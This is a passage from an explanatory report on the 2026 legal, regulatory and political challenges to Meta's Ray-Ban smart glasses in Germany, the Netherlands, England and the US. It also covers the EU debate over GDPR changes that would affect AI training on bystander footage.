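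The complaint relies on Germany's ban on devices that look like everyday objects and are meant for secret recording. A violation can bring a fine or up to two years in prison, and the state can confiscate the profits, according to Notebookcheck's *Ray-Ban Meta glasses hit with a criminal complaint in Germany*. HateAid focuses on the second-generation Wayfarer, which it considers almost impossible to tell from the ordinary Wayfarer.

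The resemblance is easy to show, but it will be harder to prove that the glasses are meant for filming people unnoticed, since they have a light to prevent that. Meta did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the complaint. Its best defence would probably be the Federal Network Agency's position that people may own, import and sell smart glasses as long as the recording function is clearly visible, for example through a light. The agency said it was watching the market but not formally investigating anyone.

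The Hamburg report came out a month later and may help HateAid. When a wearer asks the assistant about their surroundings, the second-generation glasses take a picture without lighting up, which seems hard to reconcile with the agency's condition. A court could still decide that one function that works without the light does not make the glasses a device meant for spying.

HateAid wants a ban on selling the glasses in Germany. It also wants designs that identify them as smart glasses and resist tampering, limits on recording like those for dashcams, and better access to justice for victims. The prosecutors can't grant most of these demands, because they decide whether anyone committed a crime, while the Federal Network Agency has the power to ban sales. In August the prosecutors confirmed that they had received the complaint and would carry out a routine check of whether there were grounds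 for a full investigation.

MediaMarkt's parent company said it took the complaint very seriously and that its suppliers were contractually bound to deliver lawful goods. Mister Spex said it had not received formal notice. If prosecutors opened an investigation, retailers would have a good reason to stop selling the glasses well before any verdict. In the Netherlands, Hans Anders stopped selling them because of the public debate alone.

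### The Dutch and German actions in November

Three more actions followed within eight days in November. The table sets them beside HateAid's complaint.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Claim or demand | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August | HateAid, against Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers | The sale of disguised cameras is a crime; wants a sales ban and safer designs | Prosecutors announced a preliminary check in August |
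| 19 November | Dutch data protection authority | Advises people not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for now | In effect, but not binding |
| 24 November | Federation of German Consumer Organisations, against Ray-Ban and Meta | Ray-Ban failed to warn buyers about privacy law; Meta's advertising is misleading | Pending |
| 26 November | Offlimits, Consumentenbond and other Dutch groups | Stop sales, change existing glasses and bar AI training on recordings of people in the Netherlands | Ruling expected by 24 December |

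Soares reports that the Dutch authority gave its advice after examining six models. Shops and customers can lawfully ignore the advice. The words "for general use" seem to allow exceptions for people with a particular need, such as blind wearers, and "for now" suggests the authority could change its mind if manufacturers improved their products.

The request to the Amsterdam court could have stronger effects. Stopping sales would prevent Meta from adding more cameras to Dutch streets, and the demand for changes to existing glasses, perhaps through software, would cover the pairs people already own. The ban on training would protect bystanders without relying on wearers to change a setting, which is close to what the EDPB asked of companies. The judges could grant one demand and refuse the others. The short timetable suggests an urgent procedure, so the ruling may be provisional.

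Meta has publicly argued in the Netherlands that its cameras stop working if someone covers the light, so the judges are likely to hear about Consumentenbond's sticker test. They may also have to consider Meta's broader argument that its glasses protect privacy better than phones do. That would be a fair argument against singling out one product for a sales ban, but it has little to do with whether Meta may train AI on the footage.

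In its case against Ray-Ban, the German federation argues that nobody told buyers that using the glasses in public can break privacy law. The case depends partly on the dispute over the household exemption. If Hamburg is right and most recording of strangers is unlawful, buyers can't lawfully do much of what the glasses seemed to offer and should have been told so in the shop, but if Noerr is right, there was much less to warn them about.

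The federation also accuses Meta of misleading advertising, as American buyers do in their lawsuit over Meta's privacy slogans. Meta is contesting the American claims and will probably defend its German advertising too. The federation may have an easier task than HateAid because it can win by showing that customers received poor information, without proving that the glasses are illegal.

### Courtrooms, trains and swimming pools

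In August, England and Wales began requiring court visitors to hand in Meta's glasses at the entrance and collect them when they leave, according to Eunews, a Brussels news site. The authorities worried that someone could record testimony or photograph witnesses. People can still buy the glasses and wear them in the street. The rule could inconvenience visitors whose only prescription glasses are Ray-Ban Metas.

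Courts in Philadelphia had banned smart glasses by June. Courts can restrict the glasses easily because they have staff at the door and a clear reason for secrecy. Hamburg's state parliament sought a broader ban on 2 September, when it adopted a motion calling for the glasses to be prohibited on public transport and in swimming pools. The motion does not itself impose a ban, and one on public transport would be much harder to enforce than one in a courtroom because most people can't recognise the glasses.

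Existing criminal law can also apply to wearers who film people. In September, Paris prosecutors announced several investigations into the filming of women in the street without their consent. Meta responded that it had taken steps to prevent tampering with the recording light, according to SmarterArticles, which cites AFP. Those steps are relevant if the men who filmed had disabled their lights, but not if the women didn't notice a working light.

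### The letter from Senators Wyden and Markey

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so the pressure has come from lawsuits and individual politicians. In late October, Democratic senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that they said Meta had launched its first glasses in 2021 despite having already identified risks to bystanders and vulnerable groups.

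Much of the letter draws on published reports, including 404 Media's investigation into the filming of massage workers and the accounts of contractors who saw intimate footage. The senators also cite Meta's disclosures that it may keep pictures from the AI features and train on them with help from human reviewers. They distinguish between people who knowingly request a service that involves human review and people whose private moments are shown to strangers to train AI. In a passage Cole quotes, they say training on intimate images is an invasion of privacy when the people shown have not agreed, "as is inherently the case for most bystanders".

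They asked Meta, among other things:

- what safeguards prevent the glasses from capturing, sharing or processing intimate images without consent
- whether Meta assessed how people could use the glasses for voyeurism
- whether it carried out detailed human rights checks and safety tests before release
- which images it uses to train AI
- whether people can have biometric and other data from the glasses deleted

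The last question is difficult for Meta even if it wants to help. A woman who suspects that a stranger filmed her has no account or video number to give the company. To find every picture of her, Meta might have to search its stored images using facial recognition, the technology that privacy groups most want it to avoid. It would be simpler for Meta to keep fewer pictures in the first place.

The senators wrote that Meta's commitment to privacy would ring hollow unless it could show meaningful steps to prevent the harm, and they wanted answers before Thanksgiving, 26 November. Two senators can't force a company to reply without a committee willing to issue a subpoena. Yildirim's article of 29 October lists steps Meta had already taken but includes no response from the company to the letter.

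The letter followed complaints that owners had posted online earlier in October. They said that after a software update, their glasses were recording some of their conversations without consent. Meta told Gizmodo that it had fixed the problem but didn't explain the cause. Most of the legal debate assumes that the wearer decides when to record, and a fault like this would make it hard to hold the wearer responsible.

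### What was under way before Connect

None of these actions appears to be a reaction to the products Meta launched on 23 September. *EU privacy regulators eye common approach to risks of AI-enabled smart glasses* (Brandstätter and Howse, 2026) reported on 7 August that European regulators were already preparing a statement about transparency, consent and safeguards. HateAid's complaint, the English court rule, the Hamburg report and the motion in the city's parliament also came before the keynote.

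The November actions and the senators' letter came afterwards, but they concern problems that were already public. Soon after Connect, Consumentenbond threatened to go to court over secret filming and the recording light. The senators relied on reports published between October 2025 and September 2026.

Meta's announcements at Connect did not prevent two later interventions by authorities. The senators asked about AI training five weeks after Meta had promised an opt-out for visual data. The Dutch regulator advised against camera glasses eight weeks after the keynote, when the audio glasses were already in shops. The opt-out could hardly have prevented either intervention, because both the senators and the regulator were concerned with people who would never see the setting. Meta's new measures may still have persuaded some officials in private.

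### The call for an EU position and the proposed GDPR changes

Five member states want the EU to agree on a common approach to smart glasses. According to Soares, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain are worried about facial recognition, weak protection for bystanders and new forms of gender violence. They also have a practical reason, because advice differs between countries and a tourist who follows the advice at home could still get into trouble abroad. The Swedish regulator treats filming with glasses much like filming with a phone, while the Dutch one tells people not to buy them.

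The European Commission has been reluctant to write new rules for the glasses. On 2 September its spokesperson Markus Lammert said the EU already had a robust legal framework and that data protection authorities were responsible for enforcing it. Three months later, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told ministers that the benefits for medicine and disabled people did not exempt the glasses from EU law. She accepted that the glasses needed safeguards but was confident in the existing rules.

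Those rules may soon change in Meta's favour. The "data omnibus", a package that would amend the GDPR, could explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a ground for training AI. The Council, which represents member states' governments, agreed its position in October. The text was not yet law in early December and also needs the European Parliament's agreement.

The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, which would have let people refuse AI training on their data without giving a reason. The Council removed it and referred instead to the GDPR's existing article on objections, under which a company can sometimes continue despite an objection. Kleanthi Sardeli, the lawyer at noyb, said this would reduce people's control and let companies go on training "without obstacles". The Council's text is clearly weaker than the Commission's proposal, but it mostly leaves the right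 to object as it was under the law in 2026.

Even an unconditional right to object would have limited value for someone filmed in the street. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, one of HateAid's directors, described the first hurdle by asking, "Do you know that you are filmed?" The law student and activist Theresia Crone added that it was very difficult to prove that a company had used someone's data for training. A right to object is far more useful to people who know which company has their picture, such as Instagram users, than to a passenger filmed on a tram.

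The recognition of legitimate interest could matter more, because Meta would no longer have to argue that AI training can qualify. It would probably still have to pass the balancing test, where regulators find its case weakest. The headline on Soares's article, that the overhaul "could" let Meta use the footage, is therefore about right. Much would depend on how the final text treats people who appear in the data but have no relationship with Meta.
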